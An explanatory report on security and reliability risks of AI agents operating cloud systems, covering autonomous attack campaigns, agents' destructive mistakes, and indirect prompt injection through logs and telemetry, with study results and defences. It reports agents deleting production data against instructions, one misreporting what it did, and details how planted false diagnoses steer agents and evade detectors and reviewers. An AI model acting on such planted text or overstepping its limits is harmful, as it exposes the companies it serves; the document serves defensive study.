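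The agents managed the scanning, handled errors and rotated their network addresses, all without an operator. In under six hours they compromised thousands of third-party credentials. Even 2,000 would be more than five a minute. CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers were struck by the agents' speed and how little human direction they needed, but saw nothing new in the techniques.

People still chose the goal and assembled the system. The break-in came before that, and the press accounts do not say an agent carried it out, so the six hours probably exclude it. It is less clear who wrote the playbooks. SiliconANGLE calls them preconfigured, while SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* quotes Google's researchers saying the attacker used the chatbot and instructions to "plan, build, and execute" the campaign. SecurityWeek also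 attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group known for attacks on open-source software. SiliconANGLE and CyberInsider name no group, so the attribution is best left open.

The attacker ran everything from the victim's cloud, so other organisations saw traffic from a legitimate company's addresses. Blocking known bad addresses would have done little, and rotating addresses would have weakened any rate limit that counted requests per address. Limits per credential are harder to evade this way. The victim had a better chance of noticing the attack because its own machines had started scanning other organisations' systems. CyberInsider advises defenders to restrict cloud credentials, replace exposed ones, and watch for unusual computing and API use.

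In The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, warns that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". A company that reviews its logs each morning would have found this campaign only after it had finished. The case is good evidence of how quickly intruders can now work. But the attack did not require the victim to have an AI agent of its own, so the case provides almost no evidence of how often intruders take over operations agents.

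The human share of such attacks has fallen quickly. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, agents did 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in at four to six decision points per attempt, according to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*. Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target as of September 2026, but it had by 16 November. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that compares widely used software before and after a security fix, infers the flaw, writes an attack and runs it, with no human involvement at any stage. Investigators found victim data that pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

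That system also left many traces, so an audit can still uncover such an intrusion. Preventing one depends more on installing fixes quickly, because the attacker's agents use the fix to find the vulnerability.

### Why a model's refusal is a weak control

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. This works best when the harm is visible in the request, as when someone asks for a program that steals passwords. Harm is seldom that visible in requests for cloud operations. Engineers delete databases, open firewalls, create administrator accounts and copy customer records to other accounts for good reasons, and an intruder's request can match theirs word for word. If the context is also identical, the model will refuse the harmful request as often as the routine one.

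Even a model that is quite good at telling malicious requests from legitimate ones could refuse mostly legitimate ones, because malicious requests are rare. To take invented numbers that favour the model, suppose the shop's agent receives 10,000 requests a month to delete, copy or expose something, and 10 of them are malicious. Suppose the model refuses 90% of the malicious requests and only 2% of the rest. It would block 9 malicious requests, miss one, and block about 200 legitimate ones, so only about 4% of its refusals would be correct. Engineers would soon learn to rephrase whatever it refused.

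The missing information is usually whether the requester is authorised, and anyone can claim to be. Google Cloud reported in May 2026 that a hacking group, UNC2814, had told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while researching software flaws. A model cannot check such a claim from the conversation alone.

*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how testers from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, used a similar story on an internal assistant that managed a company's code and release systems. They persuaded the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it a token for their own GitHub account. The assistant copied private code there, and the network check also allowed the transfer because GitHub was on the list of approved sites. A rule that approved particular GitHub accounts, rather than the whole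 site, would have stopped the copy even though the assistant had been deceived.

Attackers can exploit a model's refusals. SiliconANGLE describes malicious programs that contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably so that security scanners built on language models would refuse to read the file and miss the harmful code below.

Attackers who bring their own agent can also choose a model that no provider can monitor. A provider that hosts a model can close attackers' accounts, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But Google suspects that UNC6508, a China-linked group, ran openly available models inside clouds it had broken into, where no provider could monitor the prompts.

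A refusal is still worth recording. If the support manager's agent declines to copy the customer database and she rewords the request four times, someone should probably look at the conversation. The shop should also make sure the provider would reject the copy if the agent eventually agreed.

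## Mistakes in the agent's own decisions

An agent can also do harm when the request is sensible, the requester is honest and nobody has tampered with anything. It may wipe the wrong database, act on an outdated reading or keep trying a repair that can't work. Wang and colleagues analysed 199 incidents, and those without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. More companies now use agents and more people write about their failures, so the rise doesn't show that agents have become less reliable. Only 2 of the 199 incidents come from cloud operations, while 67 involve coding agents. Most of the evidence on how operations agents go wrong therefore comes from coding agents, which run similar commands with similar permissions.

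### Acting on the wrong target

Most companies keep a staging environment, a copy of their production system where they try out changes before customers see them. Its resources often have almost the same names as those in production. When an engineer at the online shop asks the agent to wipe and rebuild the staging database, the agent may search for "orders", find orders-db and orders-db-2, and wipe orders-db, the production database. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) lists this confusion between similar names as a typical failure of cloud agents.

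Acting on the wrong target was the most common cause of real-world harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, accounting for 23 of 72 incidents. In one, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ran the Terraform command that destroys everything Terraform manages, and removed the production systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community.

An agent can also run the right command on the wrong data, as in the Replit deletion of July 2025. The user had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission, and the agent afterwards misreported what it had done. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the incident, a user reports a broken search page. The agent edits the code and runs the tests, as a careful programmer would. The tests begin by recreating a table in the shared database, which deletes 1,206 production records.

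They also gave the task to two products that people use, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. Both asked for permission and deleted nothing in three runs each. That is encouraging, but six runs are too few to rule out a deletion rate of nearly 40%.

### Working from old or incomplete information

Telemetry describes the past, so an agent may act on a state that has since changed. It might find a server idle at 2:00, spend six minutes reading and planning, and then delete it, although a colleague started a job there at 2:03. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem and have dealt with it for decades. Agents make it worse because a model may take minutes to act after a check, while a script takes milliseconds. The old reading also stays in the agent's conversation, where it looks just like a fresh one.

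Some readings are old when they arrive. On AWS, a request to start a server appears in the log within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data about a day later, according to InfoQ (2026). An agent that checks the bill before every purchase is looking at yesterday's spending. If it takes *r* actions an hour and the reading is *d* hours late, it takes

r × d

actions before it can see the effect of the first one. At 20 new servers an hour and a delay of 24 hours, that makes 480 servers.

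A reading can also be current but incomplete. Wang and colleagues rebuilt an incident in which an agent copied some files and then deleted the originals. The files' contents were in iCloud, so the agent had copied only empty placeholders. Codex and Claude Code each lost the files in all three runs, because the placeholders passed the user's own check. An operations agent could lose data the same way if a backup contains only references to it.

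### Misread errors, retries and loops

When a cloud provider rejects a request, the agent has to work out why. Li and colleagues describe provider errors as late feedback because the agent detects a problem only after sending the request. The cause may be outdated information, an unknown dependency, an exhausted quota or another change in progress, and the error often doesn't show which.

When an agent misdiagnoses a fault, it makes the wrong repair. In an example from He and Yu, an agent investigates database connections that keep timing out. The fault is in the network routing, but the agent decides that a firewall is blocking traffic and opens the database to the whole internet. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly sorts agents' difficulties into planning, choosing tools, reasoning and execution, then argues that recovery from errors deserves its own category. The firewall case supports this,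 because the repair exposed the company's data and so did more harm than the timeouts.

Retries can do damage even when the original request was fine. Suppose a shop's agent asks for a new server and gets no answer within 30 seconds. The provider is still building the server, but the agent assumes the request failed and asks again under a new name. After five attempts, the shop has five servers and pays for all of them.

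An agent's loop has no natural end, since the model can always propose another attempt. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) reports an example, which Churchill (2026) retells in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial-services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger and let it write directly to the billing databases. When the agent encountered a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent then tried one correction after another, making more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent also disrupted live transactions.

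That is more than four calls a second, at roughly $3.30 each. A limit of 200 calls per task would have stopped the agent before it spent $700. The company is unnamed, so outsiders can't confirm what happened or learn why nobody had set a limit.

Loops also tend to get more expensive as they go on. In many agents, the model rereads the whole conversation at every step. If each step adds *k* tokens (the word fragments that model providers charge for), *n* steps require the model to read about

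k × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. With 1,000 new tokens per step, 100 steps come to about 5 million tokens and 200 steps to about 20 million. Providers often charge less for text the model has already processed, which softens the effect on the bill without removing it.

### Two agents with conflicting aims

Two agents can cause harm together even if each acts sensibly on what it knows. Li and colleagues give the example of a virtual machine that agent A must delete and agent B must replace. The result depends on which agent's deletion request reaches the provider first.

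| Step | B's deletion arrives first | A's deletion arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider deletes the machine for B. | The provider deletes the machine for A. |
| 2 | A's deletion fails because the machine is gone. | B's deletion fails because the machine is gone. |
| 3 | B creates the replacement. | B notices that the machine is gone and creates the replacement. |
| 4 | A tries again and deletes the replacement. | A has finished and does nothing more. |
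| Result | There is no machine, and B's work is lost. | There is a machine that A was supposed to remove. |

In both orders, each agent's last request succeeds. Both agents can truthfully report that they finished, and an engineer who looks only for failed tasks won't find one.

More careful reasoning by A would not have resolved the conflict in the first order, even though A's retry looks like the obvious mistake. If A had taken "the machine does not exist" to mean that its job was done, B would have created the replacement and left it running, so A's aim would have been lost instead of B's. Someone still has to decide whether the machine should exist. Neither agent can raise that question, because the error message reports a missing machine but not another agent's plan. Li and colleagues' CloudWeaver would supply the information about that plan.

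Agents can also interfere with each other while working on different machines. If an account's quota allows ten more processors and two agents each request eight, one request will fail for a reason unrelated to that agent's task. Human operators avoid many such conflicts by agreeing on when to make changes, and they fix the rest by hand. Agents often start work within seconds of an alert, which leaves little time to coordinate.

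### How these mistakes differ from ordinary bugs

When a model makes a bad decision, engineers are less reliably able to reproduce the mistake, correct its cause and add a test to stop it coming back than they usually are with an ordinary bug.

A model's choices vary between runs, so a single passed test is weak evidence. Harmful choices vary less than this suggests, though. When Wang and colleagues had the same model redo the harmful step in each of 208 sessions, only 14 of the harmful choices were rare slips.

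An agent's mistake may also have no faulty line of code to correct. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can point to the one that makes it confuse staging with production. A team can more easily change what the agent reads. When Wang and colleagues added a note about the hazard and its consequence after each tool result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions. A note that gave only the hazard left the rate at 58%. Even with the full note, the other four models caused harm in up to 62% of sessions. Somebody also has to find the hazard beforehand to write such a note.

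A new version of the model can change the agent's behaviour even if the company's own code stays the same. On 63 of the rebuilt incidents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models tested before it. For instance, it no longer deleted the files behind the iCloud placeholders. Another update could bring an old mistake back, so a team should repeat its tests after each one. Rerunning the rebuilt incidents on a new model costs only $0.54 to $47.

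An agent's harmful request is often valid in form. In an example from He and Yu, an agent needs to free up space on a backup disk and finds a folder named "active". It takes the name to mean that backups are being written there, but the folder contains the company's only active restore points. The agent has permission to delete files and its command has no errors, so the system deletes them.

Many of the things that go wrong with agents are still ordinary software faults. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) separate failures of the agent from manipulation by outsiders and from malfunctions of the agent's tools or resources. One of their examples of a malfunction is a tool that doesn't properly check a user's permissions before a privileged action. A programmer can find that fault by reading the code.

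The $50,000 loop involved a failed formatting tool and no spending limit, and the Replit deletion involved a database that testing and production should never have shared. Error messages also need fixing, since replacing "request failed" with "another session is updating this machine" would prevent many retries. It makes sense to start with these repairs because they help whichever model the company uses next.

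### Small error rates over many actions

The formula for an attacker's repeated attempts also applies to an agent's own errors. If each action has a probability *p* of being a harmful mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is the chance that one action is a harmful mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that gets 99.9% of its actions right (*p* = 0.001) therefore has about a 63% chance of making a harmful mistake within 1,000 actions. Reducing *p* to 0.0001 lowers that chance to about 10%, but it returns to about 63% if the company then gives the agent ten times as much work.

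An agent's mistakes are often not independent. They depend on the situation, so one mistake can help predict the next. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, and differences between models explained 2%.

Suppose 100 companies each use an agent for 1,000 actions. At 99 of them it never makes a harmful mistake. At the other, which has confusing names throughout its system, it makes one in 10% of its actions. The average error rate is still 0.001, but the chance that a randomly chosen company suffers any mistake is 1%, not the 63% the formula gives, and the one affected company can expect about 100 mistakes. The formula therefore overstates how many companies will be affected and badly understates how many mistakes one of them may suffer.

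One mistake can cause others in the same task. An agent that wrongly decides early on that orders-db is the staging copy will probably treat it as staging in every later step.

Dependence also weakens second opinions. If two models each misjudge a fraction *p* of proposed changes, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, both misjudge the same change with probability

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

For p = 10%, this gives 1% if the failures are independent (ρ = 0), 5.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 10% if the models always fail together (ρ = 1), in which case the second model adds nothing. He and Yu recommend assuming a high correlation for models of the same family until there is evidence against it. Using models from different vendors should help, but perhaps less than hoped. Wang and colleagues tested five models from four vendors, and all five caused harm in 18 of the 108 rebuilt incidents.

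### How often agents fail in tests

In an early measurement, Yang and colleagues (2025) built one prototype agent for each of the four cloud interfaces. All four agents managed virtual machines on Azure, with three tasks for creating machines, three for changing them and five for monitoring them. The researchers ran each creation task eight times with different wording and counted a run as a failure if it took more than 100 steps.

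| Interface | Creating | Changing | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python library | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Command line | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| Infrastructure as code | 100% | 33% | 40% |
| Web console | 33% | 67% | 100% |

The success rates are all multiples of a third or a fifth, so each probably comes from only three or five tasks. One task could then move a rate by 33 or 20 points, which is too coarse to rank the interfaces. The failures are more informative. One task was to convert a standard machine into a "spot" machine, which is cheaper because the provider can take it back. The infrastructure-as-code agent only had to change one setting, because Terraform handled the steps. The other agents had to save a copy of the machine, destroy it and create a new one, and they all failed while saving the copy. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but leaving long sequences of steps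 to ordinary software still seems sensible.

Newer benchmarks use harder and more realistic problems. *SREGym* (2026), from researchers at the University of Illinois, the University of Toronto and Arizona State University, has 90 problems. Agents work on a live system in which the benchmark creates faults at several layers and adds unrelated disturbances. Some faults are metastable, meaning the system stays broken after the original cause is gone. For example, a brief outage can set off so many retries that the servers can't recover. Leading agents' results differed by up to 40% between kinds of failure.

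An overall score can therefore mislead a buyer. Suppose an agent repairs 80% of simple faults and 40% of metastable ones. It would succeed 76% of the time at a company where 90% of faults are simple, but only 44% of the time at a company with the opposite mix. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) comes closer to real conditions by using a continuous benchmark driven by changes.

None of these percentages is close to what operators expect from infrastructure. Operators count reliability in nines, so 99.9% is three nines. The October benchmark *Incident-Arena* (2026) is subtitled "Getting agents to the last nine of reliability". Testing for that level of reliability takes many runs. If an agent solved all 90 problems in a benchmark of SREGym's size, its true failure rate could still be about 4% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). It would need about 3,800 runs without a failure to bring that limit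 down to 0.1%.

An agent can also fail a repair test without doing harm, for example by calling an engineer when it can't find the fault. Wang and colleagues measured harm directly. In the rebuilt incidents without an attacker, the five models caused harm in 20% to 31% of sessions. Those sessions all contained a hazard that had already led an agent to make a mistake, so the rate in everyday work should be much lower. How much lower depends on how often such hazards occur, and nobody has published a good estimate of that for cloud systems.

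### What mistakes have cost

An agent in Wang and colleagues' catalogue caused a larger loss than the $50,000 loop when it transferred $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. The hazard was a token amount in the wrong unit. None of the five current models repeated the transfer in the main tests, but a much weaker one, Llama-3.1-8B, did, so this particular mistake may be becoming less common as models improve.

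Smaller users still face the problem of agents misjudging how much computing power a job needs. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an operator asked an agent to scan DN42, a hobbyist network. The agent rented five machines with 48 virtual processors each for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled. The bill came to $6,531.30 in 24 hours, and the operator asked the community for donations. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The operator had set no spending limit, and the agent didn't need approval to rent machines.

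Most losses from agents' mistakes aren't measured in money. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 137 incidents in which agents damaged systems, lost money or acted without authorisation in a user's name. About half involved deleted data or code. The number of financial losses is unclear, because the article gives 19 in its text and 10 in its chart. Cyera sells data security, so it has a reason to look for cases of data loss, but Wang and colleagues also found that data loss was the most common harm, in 32 of 72 incidents.

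Cyera's chart also has 29 cases of hidden corruption, where the agent altered data without obvious damage. These may be the worst kind for a company that relies on backups, because if nobody notices for a month, that month's backups contain the damage too.

### When an attacker sets off the mistake

Churchill describes no attacker in the $50,000 case. But if a ledger accepts records from customers, a customer who knew about such a loop could submit a broken value on purpose. The agent would behave exactly as before, but the fault would now be a security flaw because an attacker could choose when the damage happens.

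An attacker can mislead the agent without giving it any instructions. A malformed record or a burst of fake traffic may be enough, and a filter that searches text for planted instructions won't detect either. He and Yu include this in their threat model as state tampering, in which an attacker manipulates a system's metrics so that the models judging a change receive stale or false evidence. For example, an attacker could send the online shop thousands of empty orders every evening until the agent concludes that the shop is busy and rents more servers.

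Security engineers call this kind of attack denial of wallet because its aim is to run up the victim's bill. It costs the attacker very little. InstaTunnel's *Agentic Resource Exhaustion* (2026), a vendor's blog post, compares a prompt that costs a fraction of a cent with a loop that costs the victim about $3 a minute. Fifty such loops would cost $9,000 an hour. These figures are assumptions rather than measurements, but the imbalance would remain even if prices were much lower. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks "unbounded consumption" sixth among the risks of language-model applications in 2026, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Agents Trigger Runaway Costs for Enterprises Running Automated Workflows*.

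A mistake that an agent repeats whenever it faces the same situation is far more useful to an attacker than one that happens at random once in 10,000 actions. Most of the harmful choices that Wang and colleagues replayed were not rare slips. Someone who discovers a repeatable mistake in a widely used agent could probably trigger it at many companies.

For each known mistake, the shop should find out who can create the conditions for it. Only staff can give databases confusing names, so an outsider can't easily make the agent mix up orders-db and orders-db-2, but anyone with a customer account can submit a malformed order. If the agent gets stuck in a loop on such orders, the shop should fix the loop first, even if the mix-up has happened more often.

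## Attacks through the data an agent reads

The online shop's agent can get stuck on a malformed order that contains no instructions. An outsider who can write text the agent reads can do more by including instructions. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to check whether each CV meets a job's requirements. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does so.

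In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in data that an agent reads, and the agent mistakes it for an instruction. The attacker doesn't need an account or direct access to the model. If the agent operates a cloud system, the attacker could plant the text in a support ticket, a log line or an error message.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers faced a similar problem in the 1990s with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Suppose the shop's search page builds each query by pasting the visitor's words between two quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark can end the quoted text early, and the database then reads the rest of what they typed as part of the command. Attackers have used this technique, called SQL injection, to copy and change whole databases.

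The remedy is a parameterised query:

1. The program sends the database a query with a gap where the visitor's words will go.
2. The database uses the fixed grammar of SQL to work out which parts are commands and which are values.
3. The database puts the visitor's words into the gap as a value.

The structure of the command is fixed by the third step, so the visitor can't change it, whatever words they use. This doesn't depend on anyone recognising malicious text.

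A language model has nothing like the second step. It receives the company's instructions, the engineer's request and the log lines as one sequence of tokens, and repeatedly computes

Pr(next token | all tokens so far)

Any earlier token can affect a language model's output, and the model does not reserve some tokens for commands and others for values. Developers can label outside text and train models to give it less weight. These measures make the model less likely to obey a planted sentence but can't rule it out, whereas a parameterised query makes it impossible for a database to run a value as a command. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He recommends using ordinary software to limit what the whole system can do, and warns against products whose sellers promise to stop the attack.

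Another old defence against SQL injection is escaping, or putting a special character before each quotation mark in the visitor's text so that the database treats the mark as ordinary text. Databases follow this rule exactly, but Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that models often take an escaped mark for a real boundary. When the researchers planted imitation boundaries in JSON, a common format for structured data, the attack succeeded in 31% to 43% of attempts, depending on which of six models they used.

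They distinguish two ways for the planted text to work. Let I be the instructions, T the data that a trusted system produced (such as the name of a comment's author), U the data that outsiders can write (the comment itself) and A the attacker's addition to U. In instruction injection, the model behaves as if the company had written A:

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

In data injection, it behaves as if the trusted system had produced A:

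model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

In one demonstration of data injection, a programmer tells a coding agent to apply only the fix that a project's maintainer recommends. An outsider posts a comment and formats part of it to look like a separate comment from the maintainer. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, three widely used coding agents, all accepted the fake comment as real. The agent still does the job the programmer gave it, but it relies on false information. Defences that cut the success rate of instruction injection to under 1% still let data injection through in up to half of attempts.

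### Outsiders' words in the company's own logs

Outsiders supply much of the text in a company's telemetry, though engineers usually treat it as the company's own record. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) lists several fields in cloud logs that outsiders can fill, including the names of stored files, request parameters and the string a browser sends to identify itself. An accurate log must record these strings exactly as they arrived.

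A log entry can accurately record that someone sent a request and still contain text that nobody has checked. If a visitor tries to log in under a name that doesn't exist, the server writes the time and the type of error, but the visitor supplies the name, so the trust boundary lies between parts of the same log line.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested whether an outsider could steer an operations agent this way. (AIOps is short for "AI for IT operations".) They first published the study in August 2025, and it appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The attack goes as follows:

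1. The outsider explores the public website and finds out what software it runs.
2. The outsider sends many faulty requests that contain a short text. The text gives a plausible cause for the errors and recommends a repair that would weaken the system.
3. The server rejects the requests and records them in its telemetry, including the text.
4. The burst of errors sets off an alert, which starts the agent.
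5. The agent reads the telemetry, finds the text and adopts both the diagnosis and the repair.
6. Once the agent or an engineer has applied the repair, the outsider exploits the new weakness.

The outsider has no login and doesn't know which agent or model the company uses. The attack needs only a public interface and some telemetry that records what visitors send. Triggering errors works well because a well-designed application records the input that led to each failure so that engineers can find the cause.

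In one run on a social network application, the agent first read metrics for network errors, dropped packets and memory. At its fifth step, it read the web server's log. One entry reported that a user did not exist, and it contained a diagnosis and a recommended repair where the user's name should have been. An experienced engineer would probably find that odd, but the agent copied the diagnosis into its report and recommended the repair.

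The researchers call their technique adversarial reward-hacking. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. An operations agent's task is to find a cause and a repair. The attacker supplies both, so the agent can finish without investigating further.

### What 180 trials found

Pasquini and colleagues ran the attack on three applications: the social network, an online astronomy shop and a hotel reservation system. They used two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, while Flash also supervises its own workflow and can draw on past failures. Each design ran on GPT-4o and on GPT-4.1. The harmful repairs were to install software from the attacker's source, to go back to a program version with a known flaw, or to weaken a security setting. With five repeats of each combination, that makes

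3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 180 trials

An alert went off when an application returned more than 100 errors within a minute. The agent then had up to 35 actions to reach a conclusion. Before each trial, the researchers installed the application on new virtual machines.

The attack succeeded in 90% of trials.

| What varied | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, astronomy shop 92%, hotel 82% |
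| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Older version 93%, attacker's software source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

The paper gives two different results for the hotel application. A success rate of 82% means 11 failures in 60 trials, but a chart of the reasons for failure counts 13, which would make the rate 78%. The 82% is probably right for this table, because every row then adds up to 162 successes out of 180, or 90%. The chart's percentages are also calculated from 13 failures, so the 13 isn't just a misprinted label. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but using 13 failures would only lower the overall rate from 90% to 89%.

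The differences between applications come largely from their telemetry. In the hotel system, outsiders could get text only into records of web addresses, where encoding garbled it. The astronomy shop recorded far less of what the attacker sent, about 5.5 log entries containing the planted text per 100 requests. The attack still succeeded there 92% of the time, so a company can't rely on the rarity of planted text in its logs for protection.

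A success in this study means that the agent's final recommendation matched the repair the attacker wanted, not that anyone took over a server. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the two matched. The researchers checked 20 of its judgements by hand and found no errors, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 17%. The applications had no faults of their own, so the agent had no other incident to explain the alert. During a real outage, a planted diagnosis would have to compete with evidence of the actual cause.

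The attacker doesn't need to set off an alert if the agent inspects the system on a schedule. This approach succeeded in 11 of 15 trials against Flash and GPT-4.1, the combination that had been hardest to attack.

They also replaced the false diagnosis with ten standard injection texts, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. They ran each one three times in the setting that was easiest for the attacker, with GPT-4o's external safeguards switched off. None of the 30 runs succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious in 54% of runs, ignored it in 43%, and ran out of steps in the rest. With so few runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 12%, but that is far below 90%. GPT-4o was evidently better at resisting orders in its data than at resisting a convenient but false explanation.

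### Newer models do better, but unevenly

The telemetry study tested two old models, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, so its 90% success rate is a poor estimate for an agent that a company buys today. The attack succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4o and 84% against GPT-4.1, which suggests that better models resist it more often.

In a newer test, *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted 32 attack texts in AWS logs, error reports and build output. In April 2026, Shah asked eight models to investigate and fix the reported problems, five times per text. Unlike Pasquini and colleagues, Shah counted an attack as successful only if the first dangerous command the model tried to run matched the planted one exactly. The test software intercepted every command, so nothing was harmed.

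| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command after reading harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 99% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 88% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 63% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33% | 41% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 16% | 58% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | 43% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 0% |

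Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command in 160 runs. It ran other dangerous commands in 19% of those runs but in none of its 50 runs with harmless logs, so the planted text probably still influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often with harmless logs as with logs containing planted text, so its 16% rate is weak evidence of the attack's effect. Shah's software recognised dangerous commands by their wording, and nobody has validated that method, so the figures in both columns are rough.

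Noticing the attack didn't always prevent harm. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro found a planted command suspicious and removed the outside address that the command would have sent data to. The model then ran the rest of the command, which changed a production setting.

Shah also told the models to report their findings without carrying out any fixes. The rate of planted commands fell to 30% for Llama and to under 2% for the other seven models. The instruction is useful and easy to add, but Shah did not measure what the reports contained. A model that followed it could still pass a false diagnosis to an engineer.

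More recent models have mixed results. The injection exploits that Wang and colleagues rebuilt rarely led to harm, but those attacks were already public, and an attacker can write a new text for each target. In *SIR* (August 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash damaged a user's file after reading a forum comment that presented the damaging step as a fix. Recent papers do not always test recent models. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (May 2026), which studied injection through security logs, tested only GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024.

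Neither Pasquini and colleagues nor Shah tested the models on sale in December 2026, so a company should run such tests on its own agent. It should also account for repeated attempts, because an attacker can send faulty requests with almost no effort or expense.

### Why detectors and reviewers miss a false diagnosis

Several companies sell detectors that scan text for prompt injection before a model reads it. Pasquini and colleagues ran three detectors on every line their agents received. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all the false diagnoses, and DataSentinel, an academic detector, caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean lines. They missed most of the false diagnoses because they had learned to recognise a different kind of text.

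Most detectors look for commands aimed at a model, such as an order to forget its instructions. A false diagnosis doesn't need to contain such a command. It may say only that an old version of a program is causing the errors and that an upgrade would help, as honest engineers often write. It is malicious because it is false and a stranger wrote it, but a detector can't learn either fact from the wording.

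The text surrounding an attack also affects whether detectors catch it. In Shah's test of 32 attack texts planted in logs, Microsoft's detector caught one and Google's caught none, while Amazon's didn't inspect the results of an agent's tools. The detectors caught the same texts when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log format. Timestamps and error codes made the planted text look like routine operations, so a detector's score on isolated sentences is weak evidence of how well it will do on logs.

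A person who approves the repair may not catch it either. In the social network example, the attacker's text mentioned an unsuitable web server version but did not give its number. The agent looked up the exact version, which the attacker couldn't see, and put it in the report. An engineer who checked that number would find it correct and might then trust the rest of the diagnosis more.

Choi and colleagues describe the same problem with coding agents, which by default ask the user to approve each command. The agents concluded from the fake comment that the maintainer had recommended the fix, and they repeated this in their explanations. A user who read only the explanation would have had good reason to approve. Neither team measured how often real reviewers are fooled.

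It would probably help to show the reviewer the raw log line next to the diagnosis and mark which words came from outside the system. A repair recommendation where a username should be is much easier to notice in the raw line than in a summary. The reviewer would need time to look, however, and is likely to have little at 3:47 a.m.

### Replacing outsiders' text with labels

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence called AIOpsShield. It doesn't try to judge whether a text is malicious. It removes the outsiders' words from the telemetry before the agent reads them:

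1. Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends the application faulty requests of the kind an attacker would send, with a unique marker word in each field.
2. The defender searches the logs, metrics and request traces for the marker. Wherever it turns up, an outsider could have put text.
3. For each such entry, the software creates a template that separates the server's own words from the outsider's. A language model writes the templates for loosely structured logs, and ordinary code handles strictly structured data.
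4. During operation, AIOpsShield compares each new entry with the templates and replaces the outsider's text with a neutral label such as "User#12".

The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 500 errors. Engineers can still read the original entries.

This restores some of the protection of parameterised queries. A server usually builds its log messages from fixed patterns in its code, so ordinary software can separate the pattern from the visitor's words. That wouldn't work for support tickets, because the agent needs to read the outsider's words. Choi and colleagues found that cleaning the data also stopped their attacks on web and coding agents, but made the agents much less useful.

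In the telemetry study, AIOpsShield created 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel system and 132 for the astronomy shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded. The test was fairly easy, though, because the defence found the fields to protect with the same crawling and request-sending software that the attack used to find fields to fill. An attacker with a different tool, or more patience, might find a field that the defence had missed.

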